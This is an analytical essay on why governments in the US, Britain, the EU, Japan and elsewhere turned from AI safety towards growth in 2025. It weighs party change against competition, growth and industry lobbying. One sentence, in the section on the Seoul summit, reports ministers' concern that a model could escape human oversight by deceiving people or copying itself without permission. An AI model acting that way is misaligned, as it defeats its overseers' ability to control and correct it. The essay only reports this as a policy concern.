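# Party Politics or Shared Pressures? What Comparing Governments Shows About the 2025 Turn Away from AI Safety

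## What changed in AI policy between 2023 and 2025

The AI safety retreat was a shift by governments, mainly in 2025, from limiting the risks of advanced artificial intelligence towards promoting its growth and use. The United States made this shift under a Republican president, Britain under Labour and Canada under the Liberals. France, the European Commission and Japan made it too. Governments rarely call it a retreat and usually describe it as a focus on opportunity. The natural starting point for measuring the change is November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

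### The summits

That month 28 countries, including the United States and China, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park, near London, for the first AI Safety Summit. They agreed on a text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It mainly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, whether deliberate or accidental. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named problems of control, where a system does something its makers did not intend. They agreed to write their own risk-based policies and to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, but none promised a law. The declaration also includes a line in favour of "pro-innovation" regulation,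 so such language was in use before 2025.

Britain also used the summit to launch what ministers told Parliament was the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United States set up its own at the same time. Torchio (2025) points out in *The Paris Summit* that these institutes have no power to regulate. They do research, evaluate models and advise the people who write the rules. Renaming an institute or changing its task therefore doesn't change companies' legal duties.

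The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept safety on the agenda but gave more room to economic growth. Leaders of ten countries and the EU declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be connected goals. The summit texts, which the Australian government collected under the title *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), are more specific about danger than anything from Bletchley. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help a terrorist group or another non-state actor make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds, levels of risk that would count as severe unless developers took precautions, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

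The next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was renamed the AI Action Summit. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed its final statement (AI Action Summit, 2025). Their priorities were access to AI for poorer countries, innovation, jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The word "safe" appears in lists of adjectives. The signatories expressed gratitude for the Bletchley and Seoul summits' work on safety, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. The statement does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control, and it does not include the thresholds that ministers had wanted by then.

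The organisers of the Paris summit had the material to give safety more attention. The full International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI, had just come out, and a group of companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary from the British defence think tank, describes a programme that sidelined the scientists and left out any follow-up with the companies, under banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons.

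Some of the contrast between Bletchley and Paris comes from the hosts. Britain had called a small meeting about safety, while France wanted a large gathering on AI and the public interest, with participants from over 100 countries. A text that so many parties can sign tends to be general. But the change is harder to attribute to France alone since the next summit, which India hosted in February 2026. It was the fourth in the series (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and its declaration contains neither "safety" nor "risk" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The declaration recommends voluntary, industry-led measures for security, and this time both the United States and Britain signed.

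### The G7 as a second measure

The G7 is better for this purpose because its membership stays the same and only the presidency rotates. The members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the EU also takes part.

On 30 October 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 leaders recognised a "need to manage risks" from advanced AI and welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for the companies that develop it (G7, 2023). The code, which came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, talks the group had begun that year, includes testing for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. In June 2024, in Apulia, Italy, the G7 leaders pledged to "harness the benefits and manage the risks" of AI. They also wanted their AI safety institutes to work more closely together, according to Digital Watch's *G7 Italy summit unveils AI action plan*.

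At the June 2025 summit in Alberta, Canada, leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity". The journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) observed in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the statement does not contain the word "safety".

The count proves less than it seems to, because the word occurs only once in the 2023 leaders' statement, in the name of the British summit. A comparison of the substance is more informative. In 2023 the leaders wanted AI that was "safe, secure, and trustworthy". In 2025 they wanted AI that was "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" (G7, 2025), and "safe" appears only in the title of a 2024 plan. The remaining worries are mostly about pressure on energy grids, privacy, jobs and intellectual property, and the chance that poorer countries will miss the technology altogether. Deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological attacks, both of which Kraus looked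 for, are absent. Most of the text is about how governments and small firms can adopt AI.

The leaders still cited the Hiroshima process several times and promised to publicise the scheme under which companies report on how they follow its code. But the code's purpose had shifted. The promise appears under a heading about unlocking opportunity through trust, and the leaders presented the scheme as a way to make small businesses comfortable with buying AI.

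Kraus also examined earlier G7 declarations, which complicate the description of 2025 as a "retreat". Those from 2016 to 2018 were enthusiastic about AI, and the heavy emphasis on risk began only in 2023, after ChatGPT. The alarm of 2023 and 2024 may therefore be the exception that needs explaining, and 2025 partly a return to normal. However, the 2025 statement includes less about risk than the 2018 declaration, in which leaders still committed to encouraging industry to deal with safety, security and misuse.

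Frontier models returned to the G7's agenda in 2026. In the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), issued at Evian in France, G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss "potential risks" from AI, and asked the group's cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, adds that the leaders agreed on impartial evaluations of AI models. The statement's passage on AI uses the vocabulary of banking and cybersecurity, and still does not use the word "safety".

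### The American sequence

The United States federal government changed course faster and more openly than the others. President Joe Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on the same day in October 2023 that the G7 welcomed its code. The order opens with AI's potential for "both promise and peril". It gave over 50 federal bodies more than 100 specific tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024).

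Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (US Code note, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Within days he issued a second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, in which he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for AI. In February Vice President JD Vance complained in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety".

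Some months later the administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name. The AI Action Plan, published in July, has a section titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" and recommends deleting references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from a federal guide to managing AI risk. But the plan also addresses some AI risks, as Kraus acknowledges, and the American institute continued to operate.

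### Four things to check

"Retreat" can mean several things, and a good deal of disagreement about it comes from people looking at different ones. Four can be checked separately:

1. Official language, meaning what governments write in declarations and strategies and what leaders say in speeches. This is the easiest to compare across countries and the cheapest to change.
2. Binding law: what is in force, what governments have repealed or delayed, and which bills they have dropped.
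3. Institutions. Does a body that tests advanced models still exist, and what is its job?
4. Money, in the sense of public spending on testing and safety research. Large sums for data centres do not count as a retreat here unless they come out of that spending.

Nearly all the statements compared above are evidence of how governments talked about AI. In the United States, law and institutions changed too, although the law was an executive order, which a president can issue and a successor can revoke. Congress had explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, and by 2025 it was considering a ban on most state AI laws with no federal law to replace them.

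In the European Union, leaders began to talk about AI much as Washington did, but the law changed little. At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that Europe would simplify its rules and said "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of leading the race and announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis from a research group that studies digital policy, took this as proof that competition had replaced safety as the EU's main concern. That is a fair description of the language, but the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and requires developers to assess risks, was law both before and after the speeches. In the first half of 2025, the Commission did withdraw a planned directive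 on liability for harm caused by AI, but it was only a proposal and had never been binding.

Risk policy also continued elsewhere in 2025. Kraus lists new AI laws in California, Texas and Utah, an agreement between the Canadian and British institutes, joint testing by several institutes, and the international scientific report, but regards these as increasingly the exception. That seems right for what leaders said in public, but it is less clear for the institutes, whose technical work was always less public than the summits. RUSI pointed to Britain's continued investment in its institute as a sign that the country might still defend what it had started at Bletchley.

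Governments say they chose opportunity without giving up anything that mattered. Britain called its 2025 strategy the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the G7 promised to take small firms "from uncertainty to opportunity". This account has some basis. Torchio, who thought the Paris summit failed on safety, still described the new approach as combining safety and growth, and saw some advantage in it for Europe. But the 2025 summit and G7 texts go into detail on growth and give almost none on safety.

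### Three explanations

Why so many governments moved in the same direction at about the same time is a separate matter, and observers tend to name several causes at once. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, mentions changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition, without choosing among them. Kraus puts the Trump administration first but thinks it cannot explain everything. Three explanations cover most of the ground:

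- The partisan explanation: policy turned because a party with different views on AI took office.
- The structural explanation: policy turned because of pressures that bear on any party in office, namely growth, competition and the power of industry.
- The US influence explanation: other governments turned because the new American administration pressed them, or changed what was in their interest.

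Party politics could explain the turn away from AI safety in some countries, and shared pressures could explain it in others. What caused the American turn is a separate question from whether a country needs a change of party to make one. Trump's election could fully explain the American turn, but a change of party isn't necessary if governments that kept the same party in power also turned.

The cause of the turn away from AI safety matters to both supporters and opponents of safety policy. If the cause was party politics, electing a different party could reverse the turn. If it was structural pressure, a new government facing the same pressure would probably keep most of its predecessor's policy, whatever it had said in opposition. And if it was American influence, British and Canadian voters have less say over their own countries' AI policy than American voters do.

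## The case that a change of party drove the turn

Political scientists were debating whether parties matter long before AI policy existed. In *Political Parties and Macroeconomic Policy*, Hibbs (1977) argued that unemployment hurts poorer voters most, while richer voters worry more about inflation. He therefore expected left-wing governments to accept some inflation to keep people in work, and right-wing governments to accept some unemployment to keep inflation down. He found this pattern across 12 countries in Western Europe and North America. In the United States and Britain, unemployment also tended to fall under Democratic and Labour governments and rise under Republican and Conservative ones.

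Partisan theory holds that parties answer to different supporters, so policy changes when office changes hands. In Hibbs's version the supporters are voters, while looser versions also include donors. A rival theory holds that if politicians care only about winning, both parties in a two-party system should chase the voter in the middle and end up with the same policy, a result that *Macroeconomics and Politics* traces to the economist Anthony Downs. Partisan theory instead assumes that politicians want different things and, as *Political Cycles and the Macroeconomy* puts it, stick to their platform once they are in office.

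The evidence since Hibbs is mixed. *Partisan Politics* (Potrafke 2016) reviewed about 100 studies of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Left-wing governments ran a larger state than right-wing ones until the 1990s, but the difference has shrunk since then. Parties still differ on privatization and market deregulation, which helps the partisan explanation because AI safety policy looks more like regulation than like managing inflation. Corporate tax, where governments compete for investment as they do in AI, is a less favorable precedent. *Partisan Politics in Corporate Tax Competition* (Osterloh and Debus 2009) found that left-wing leaders in Europe set higher rates, but that the effect of party declined over three decades as competition between countries intensified.

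Potrafke also says plainly that none of the OECD studies shows causation. Voters may remove a government because of its policies, or some third factor may affect both votes and policy. His later review, *Government Ideology and Economic Policy-Making in the United States* (2017), reports that the American economy grew 1.79 percentage points a year faster under Democratic presidents from 1949 to 2012. Yet the economists who measured that gap attributed much of it to oil prices, productivity and conditions abroad. AI policy is easier to attribute to a president in one respect, because an executive order is itself a policy and depends less on luck than economic growth does. But it remains uncertain whether a president from the other party would have signed the same order.

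### The American handover

The federal government's turn in January 2025 probably would not have happened without a change of party. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, little more than a month after Biden signed his AI order, Trump promised to cancel it "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). Republicans put the promise in their platform in July 2024, calling the order "dangerous" and saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. They wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead, as quoted in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. Trump canceled Biden's order on his first day in office, and in the order that replaced it he called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Fortune, 2025).

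This sequence is the best evidence for the partisan explanation, because pressures that built up over the winter of 2024–25 can't have produced a promise that was already a year old.

The Democrats' 2024 platform, by contrast, called for regulation to close the gap between the pace of innovation and the rules for it, GZERO Media reported. Their candidate, Kamala Harris, told the party's convention that America would beat China in AI, so both campaigns used the language of competition. A Harris administration might well have moved towards growth, but it seems much less likely that it would have revoked its own party's order on day one.

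Most Republican voters were probably not pressing for this. Fortune (2024) noted during the campaign that AI was not yet a top concern for them, and that Vance's views were partly shaped by his ties with Silicon Valley figures who wanted less regulation. Part of the hostility may have been about Biden's method rather than AI. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the platform an unsurprising backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI law by decree. Both points are consistent with the partisan explanation, which requires only that the two parties' politicians wanted different policies, whether because of donors, ideology or dislike of the other side.

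### Was AI already a party issue?

If the parties had agreed about AI until Trump took up the issue, the turn would look more like his own decision than his party's. Two surveys of American politicians from before the turn offer evidence on whether the parties agreed.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. This only suggests convergence, because the difference between the two parties' shifts was not statistically significant. Hatz and colleagues also drew a new sample each time, so they can't tell whether any individual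 official changed their mind.

The same officials mostly agreed across party lines about what AI would do to the country, but they disagreed about remedies. Republicans were less supportive of rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, of audits for hiring bias, and of nearly all the listed economic measures. This fits partisan theory fairly well, since two parties can see the same danger and still differ on how much government they want. But these were local officials, and in Potrafke's American review, party hardly affects local economic policy, though it clearly affects state policy.

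Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 for *How New Issues Become Polarized* and received answers from 129, in 44 states. Majorities of both parties thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96% of respondents favoured the broad goal of "careful management". The parties split on more specific questions, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation. Republicans also ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to.

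Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with the legislative history of four enacted measures, and they describe four triggers that can turn a new issue into a party fight:

- **The definition of the problem.** In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that scores defendants awaiting trial. It ran into opposition while its supporters talked about racial bias. They dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias, kept the one for transparency, and the bill passed unanimously in a legislature that Republicans dominated.
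- **The policy tool.** Illinois legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must tell applicants when AI reviews their video interviews. Two years later some Republicans voted against making firms report the race of applicants.
- **The participants.** When Colorado took up insurers' use of AI in 2021, insurance associations lined up against civil rights and consumer groups, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022 six academics spoke for limits on facial recognition in the same state. The companies that made the software had few allies, and some Republicans voted yes.
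- **The policy field.** A bill takes on the quarrels of the field it lands in. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime.

The survey's weak point is its response rate of about 2%. The sample resembles the full population of legislators on sex, chamber and length of service, but it has too many Republicans (65% of the sample against 54% of all legislators). Legislators who answer an email about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and weighting by party doesn't correct for that. Nobody replied from California or Texas, and only about 43 respondents were Democrats. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they would leave out any bill that died because of a party fight.

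The timing of this evidence matters more here. The legislators answered before ChatGPT existed, the four measures date from 2019 to 2022, and the second survey of local officials ended months before Biden signed his order. None of this evidence is about frontier AI, though it can show that the conditions for a party split existed. Jacobson and colleagues say that the opening for bipartisan work has since narrowed, but part of their evidence is the renaming of the American AI safety institute and the US government's conduct at the Paris summit. Those events are part of the turn itself, so citing them as proof that polarization caused it would be circular.

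Still, the triggers suggest how a party dispute could have reached frontier safety. Biden's order covered threats to civil rights and privacy as well as national security, as Time noted when the platform appeared. The evidence from Idaho and Colorado suggests that Republicans would attack the civil rights material, and "Radical Leftwing ideas" reads like an attack on it. The order also covered the testing of powerful models, which lost its legal basis when the order was revoked. This is an inference from state to federal politics, but it would explain why Republicans could oppose the order without having campaigned for more dangerous AI.

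Public opinion fits the theory less well. In June 2025, five months after the handover, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to the Pew Research Center report *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Tech Brew (2025) lists three other polls with similar agreement between the parties.

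Republicans and Democrats did diverge on trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024 and February 2026. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Distrust of AI companies was nearly equal in 2024, at 60% and 59%, but by 2026 it was 53% among Republicans and 65% among Democrats.

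So a gap in attitudes to the companies opened after the turn. Voters seem to have taken their cue from whoever holds the White House, which is the reverse of Hibbs's theory, where voters' interests come before the policy and shape it. The partisan explanation still holds, but as a theory about politicians and donors.

### Two versions and what they predict

People who say that a change of party caused the turn may mean either of two things. In the left-right version, which is partisan theory proper, right-wing parties want less regulation, so policy loosens when they win and tightens when they lose. In the looser reset version, any new government drops its predecessor's projects and starts its own. *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, applies something like the reset version to Britain. It argues that Labour's victory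 in July 2024 caused the country's move from leading on AI safety to adopting AI in public services.

Britain can't support both versions equally. Labour is the more left-wing of the two main parties, so on the left-right version its victory should have brought more safety regulation. The two versions also part ways elsewhere:

| | Centre-left governments abroad | American states | Periods without a change of party |
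|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right version | They keep their safety policy, or give up less of it than right-wing governments do | Democratic states regulate AI more than Republican states | Little movement |
| Reset version | They change course if they have just replaced another party, whatever their ideology | Policy moves after a change of party, with no lasting gap between Democratic and Republican states | Little movement |

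The states offer the fairest test of the left-right version, especially where one party has a trifecta (the governorship and both chambers of the legislature), because the other party can't block its bills. Based on Jacobson and colleagues' work, the party gap should be wide on bills that address discrimination or impose heavy duties on firms, and narrow on bills that only require disclosure. Studies of state roll-call votes and of which states adopt AI laws can test this.

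The two versions agree about periods without a handover, so those periods test the whole explanation. It would count against both versions if a government turned away from safety while the same party stayed in office, or if Washington returned to safety measures before Republicans lose the White House. Potrafke mentions a later model of Hibbs's that might explain such cases, in which parties revise their aims in light of experience. But anyone who uses that model has to say what the experience was, and if it would have changed the other party's aims too, the explanation is no longer about party.

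The reset version is harder to disprove. It predicts that policy will change but not in which direction, so almost any new government will seem to confirm it.

### Countries where no party owns AI

The main objection to the left-right version is that it may explain nothing outside the United States. Parties fight over issues that voters already associate with one of them, as they associate welfare with the left. Where voters don't associate AI with any party, the election winner is a poor guide to AI policy. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, cite earlier research in which parties often avoided technological issues when it was unclear which party voters associated with them. Their own data are consistent with this. They collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, and even in 2026 fewer than 1% dealt with AI and work.

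Parties do divide when they speak about AI and jobs. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mostly present AI as an opportunity and want to speed up its adoption. The radical left wants restrictions, and greens split evenly. Social democrats see threat and opportunity about equally, but their proposals lean towards adoption. These positions may not extend to safety, since a party could favour AI in offices and still want strict testing of frontier models. If they do, the dividing line runs to the left of the social democrats, and a change from a centre-right to a centre-left government would not cross it.

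That narrower version of partisan theory is consistent with Labour's enthusiasm for AI, but it doesn't explain much about countries where the usual alternatives are centre-left and centre-right. Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties are more favourable to AI than opposition parties after accounting for party family, country and year, which suggests that holding office matters as well as ideology. A defender of the partisan explanation can accept all this and claim only that party explains the American turn, where the two parties had promised different things and the winner did what he had promised. Labour's actions in Britain are not evidence for or against that claim about America.

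## The case that growth, competition and industry power drove it

Chueri and Törnberg find that governing parties are more favourable to AI than opposition parties. The structural explanation would predict this difference, which is harder to explain with partisan theory. A party in office has to find tax revenue, and voters blame it when investment goes elsewhere. An opposition party can worry about AI without facing those pressures. If the pressures are strong enough, Labour, the Canadian Liberals and the Republicans could end up with similar AI policies while agreeing on little else.

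Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, attributes the EU's shift from safety to "competitiveness" to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth, without ranking them. Kraus adds geopolitical competition and AI's commercial success. Apart from American pressure, these explanations involve three separate mechanisms: growth, competition and industry power. Which governments turn, and when, should differ depending on the mechanism.

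### Growth

A government with weak productivity and a tight budget can raise taxes, cut services or hope to get more output from the same workers. The first two are unpleasant, and AI makes the third seem realistic. If this pressure drove policy, governments in the countries with the weakest growth should have turned away from AI safety the most.

The economic gain from AI is uncertain. Chatham House cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add only about 0.5% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. That is about 0.05% a year, too little to rescue a government's budget. The economic pressure therefore depends on what governments hope AI will do, and a finance ministry that believed Acemoglu would feel little of it.

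Slow growth cannot by itself explain why policy changed around 2025, because British productivity has been sluggish since the 2008 financial crisis and Japan's growth has been weak since the 1990s. The best candidate for what changed is AI's commercial record. In 2023 ministers had seen a clever chatbot and some alarming warnings, but by mid-2025 they could see an industry with large revenues. OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and its rival Anthropic was reportedly making over $333 million a month, according to Kraus.

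The United States fits the prediction poorly. Its economy grew faster than those of Britain, France and Japan in 2023 and 2024, yet its government turned furthest from AI safety. Growth could still explain much of the turn in Europe and Japan, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the American turn.

The pursuit of growth also explains governments' new enthusiasm for AI better than it explains the missing safety language. A government that wants AI to raise output has a reason to subsidise data centres and train civil servants to use chatbots, but it has a reason to drop safety rules only if those rules slow AI down. It could pursue adoption and keep testing frontier models.

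### Competition as a game between two governments

The competition mechanism supplies a reason to drop the rules. Suppose governments A and B each decide whether to regulate AI developers. The numbers stand for how well each government does, with A's payoff first:

| | B regulates | B does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not regulate** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose whether to regulate AI, and each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If only one regulates, it gets 1 because firms and investment leave for its rival, which gets 4. If both regulate, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 2. A does better by not regulating whether B regulates (4 rather than 3) or not (2 rather than 1), and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 2, although both would have preferred the 3 from both regulating.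 This is a prisoner's dilemma. The game leaves out both governments' ideologies, which makes it an attractive explanation for similar behaviour by different parties.

But the result depends on the payoffs. If a government got 2.5 instead of 4 for holding back while the other regulates, with the other payoffs unchanged, neither would have a reason to abandon joint regulation, because each would get 3 by continuing to regulate.

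Joint regulation is then stable, but so is joint inaction, because a government that regulates alone gets 1 instead of 2. Each government's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A expects to do better by regulating only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to regulate. Even without legal force, summits and shared codes of conduct could help by making each side more confident that the other will regulate, but they could also fail to do so. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026), a short essay from the Indian think tank Takshashila, describes a loop in which insecure states refuse binding commitments, the resulting agreements reassure nobody, and the states stay insecure.

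Governments also face each other more than once. Even with the original payoffs, joint regulation can last if each government expects that one defection would end it for good and values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. This no longer works if a government thinks that whoever gets ahead first stays ahead, since there would be no later round in which to punish the defector.

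Actual competition differs from the game because some rules apply to companies wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell in the EU, so a developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply or give up the European market. Companies can much more easily escape rules that bind only firms based in a country. If competition for firms drove the turn, governments should have weakened those rules first, and governments with their own AI developers to protect should have turned more sharply than governments without any. France's concern for its start-up Mistral, which Kraus describes, fits the second prediction.

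### What governments believe regulation costs

The 4 and the 1 in the table are guesses about what happens to a country that regulates alone. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) argues against an AI race without rules and says that governments have guessed badly. He rejects the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. He writes more about rivalry between the United States and China than about competition for investment, but both depend on the same estimate of how much a country loses by regulating.

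Abiri says the belief depends on three assumptions all being true: a country that gets ahead can stay ahead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer despite the rush.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting American lead comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare different models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over the same period, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri thinks the lead shrank because AI spreads easily. Running a model became 280 times cheaper in two years, developers released about two-thirds of new foundation models openly in 2023, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change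 employers.

These figures weaken the assumption but don't disprove it. Users' votes on chat answers are a poor measure of a model's usefulness to an army or a laboratory, and the comparison stops in early 2025. Abiri also concedes that racing might be rational if even a year's lead brought a decisive strategic benefit.

His case on the cost of rules is mostly by analogy:

- Britain's financial regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision. Authorisation was 40% faster under this scheme, and participants raised 15% more funding.
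- After a 1992 law introduced fees for drug companies and later reforms built on it, the median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9.
- Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, with digital regulation playing a smaller part.
- China, supposedly the lax rival, has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023. Regulators held back Baidu's for about six months.

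The Chinese example is the most useful because it is about AI and bears directly on the game. If the rival regulates too, the payoff of 4 that everyone fears is not available. The other examples are weaker. The regulator chooses which financial firms to admit to its scheme, so those firms may have been better prospects anyway. Faster drug reviews support funding regulators properly as much as they support having rules. An investor survey that Abiri offers as early evidence on AI regulation is about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

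Abiri admits that badly designed rules can do damage. He reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 crisis, raised the sector's costs by over $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. He concludes that a rule's design matters more than whether there is one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a compatible result with a mathematical model of two developers, a generalist and a specialist, who must meet minimum safety levels set by a regulator. In the model, weak minimums can backfire, but well-chosen ones improve safety and leave both developers better off. The model doesn't include governments competing for firms, so it can't settle whether a country that regulates alone would lose them.

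On security, Abiri argues that a country racing without safeguards soon gives its adversaries the same capabilities. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody controls.

In the game, a short-lived lead lowers the rival's payoff of 4, low-cost regulation raises the lone regulator's payoff of 1, and shared danger lowers the payoff of 2 that each government gets when neither regulates. If the rival's payoff falls to 2.5 and the lone regulator's rises above 2, regulating becomes the better choice whatever the other government does.

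Competition may still have driven the turn, because a government that wrongly believes in the 4 will behave as if it were real. But the pressure is less "structural" if it depends on a belief, since parties can believe different things. Abiri finds the language of an AI race on both sides of American politics. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in 2023 that innovation had to be the "north star", and Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. The parties differed on regulation. Republicans warned of overreach, while Democrats argued that good guardrails could help America lead. Both parties may therefore have been playing the same game with different estimates of one payoff, in which case the partisan and structural explanations partly overlap.

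Companies supply many of these estimates. OpenAI told the American government in March 2025 that state AI laws could undermine competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI also told Britain that developers decide where to train models based partly on how easy compliance is.

### Industry power, with and without lobbying

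That last remark to Britain could be lobbying or a plain statement of fact, but the political scientist Charles Lindblom would have said the difference hardly matters. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he pointed out that market economies leave decisions about investment and jobs to private firms. Governments can't order firms to invest, so they have to offer inducements, and politicians who want to be re-elected will think about what business needs even without being lobbied. Political scientists now call the influence this gives firms the structural power of business.

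Britain looks like an example. Chatham House says its new government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on securing American investment. The institute generally sees investment as having a stronger "gravitational pull" than policy. It adds that governments depend on firms for knowledge as well as money, because regulators mostly lack the computing resources and staff to examine frontier models themselves and must rely on what developers report or agree to show them.

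Business often loses, which Lindblom's theory has trouble explaining. Pepper Culpepper offered an answer in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), a study of corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. While voters took no interest, managers usually got the rules they wanted because politicians deferred to managers' expertise. Once the public began to pay attention, politicians gave less weight to expertise and lobbying and more to votes.

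Frontier AI safety in 2025 was well suited to quiet politics because it was technical and AI had not been a top concern for voters in the American election a few months earlier. The industry's later behaviour suggests that it preferred to keep the issue quiet. When a political fund backed by AI investors began to advertise in the 2026 congressional races, it planned to talk about jobs and immigration, if necessary without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

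Culpepper's theory implies that the industry should lose more often as public attention to AI rises. On Lindblom's view, the pressure should persist, because governments need investment just as much when the public is watching.

### The money in Brussels and Washington

Lobbying over digital policy in Brussels has grown quickly. The digital industry's annual spending on it rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Meta spends the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025,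 up from 699 two years earlier, and that companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025, often with AI rules on the agenda.

The underlying figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign for tighter controls on lobbying. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) puts spending by the 23 biggest technology lobbyists at €73 million, 57.8% more than in 2020. This total covers only organisations that declare at least €1 million, so it doesn't show a fall from the €151 million. The same report describes five workshops that the Commission held before proposing its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act. Of the 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

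All these sums come from a voluntary register. The corrections that followed the campaigners' complaint in 2025 mostly lowered the declared amounts, although the campaigners stress that firms under-report. Across all industries, registrants added about €2.5 million to their declarations, while reductions and deleted entries came to over €45 million.

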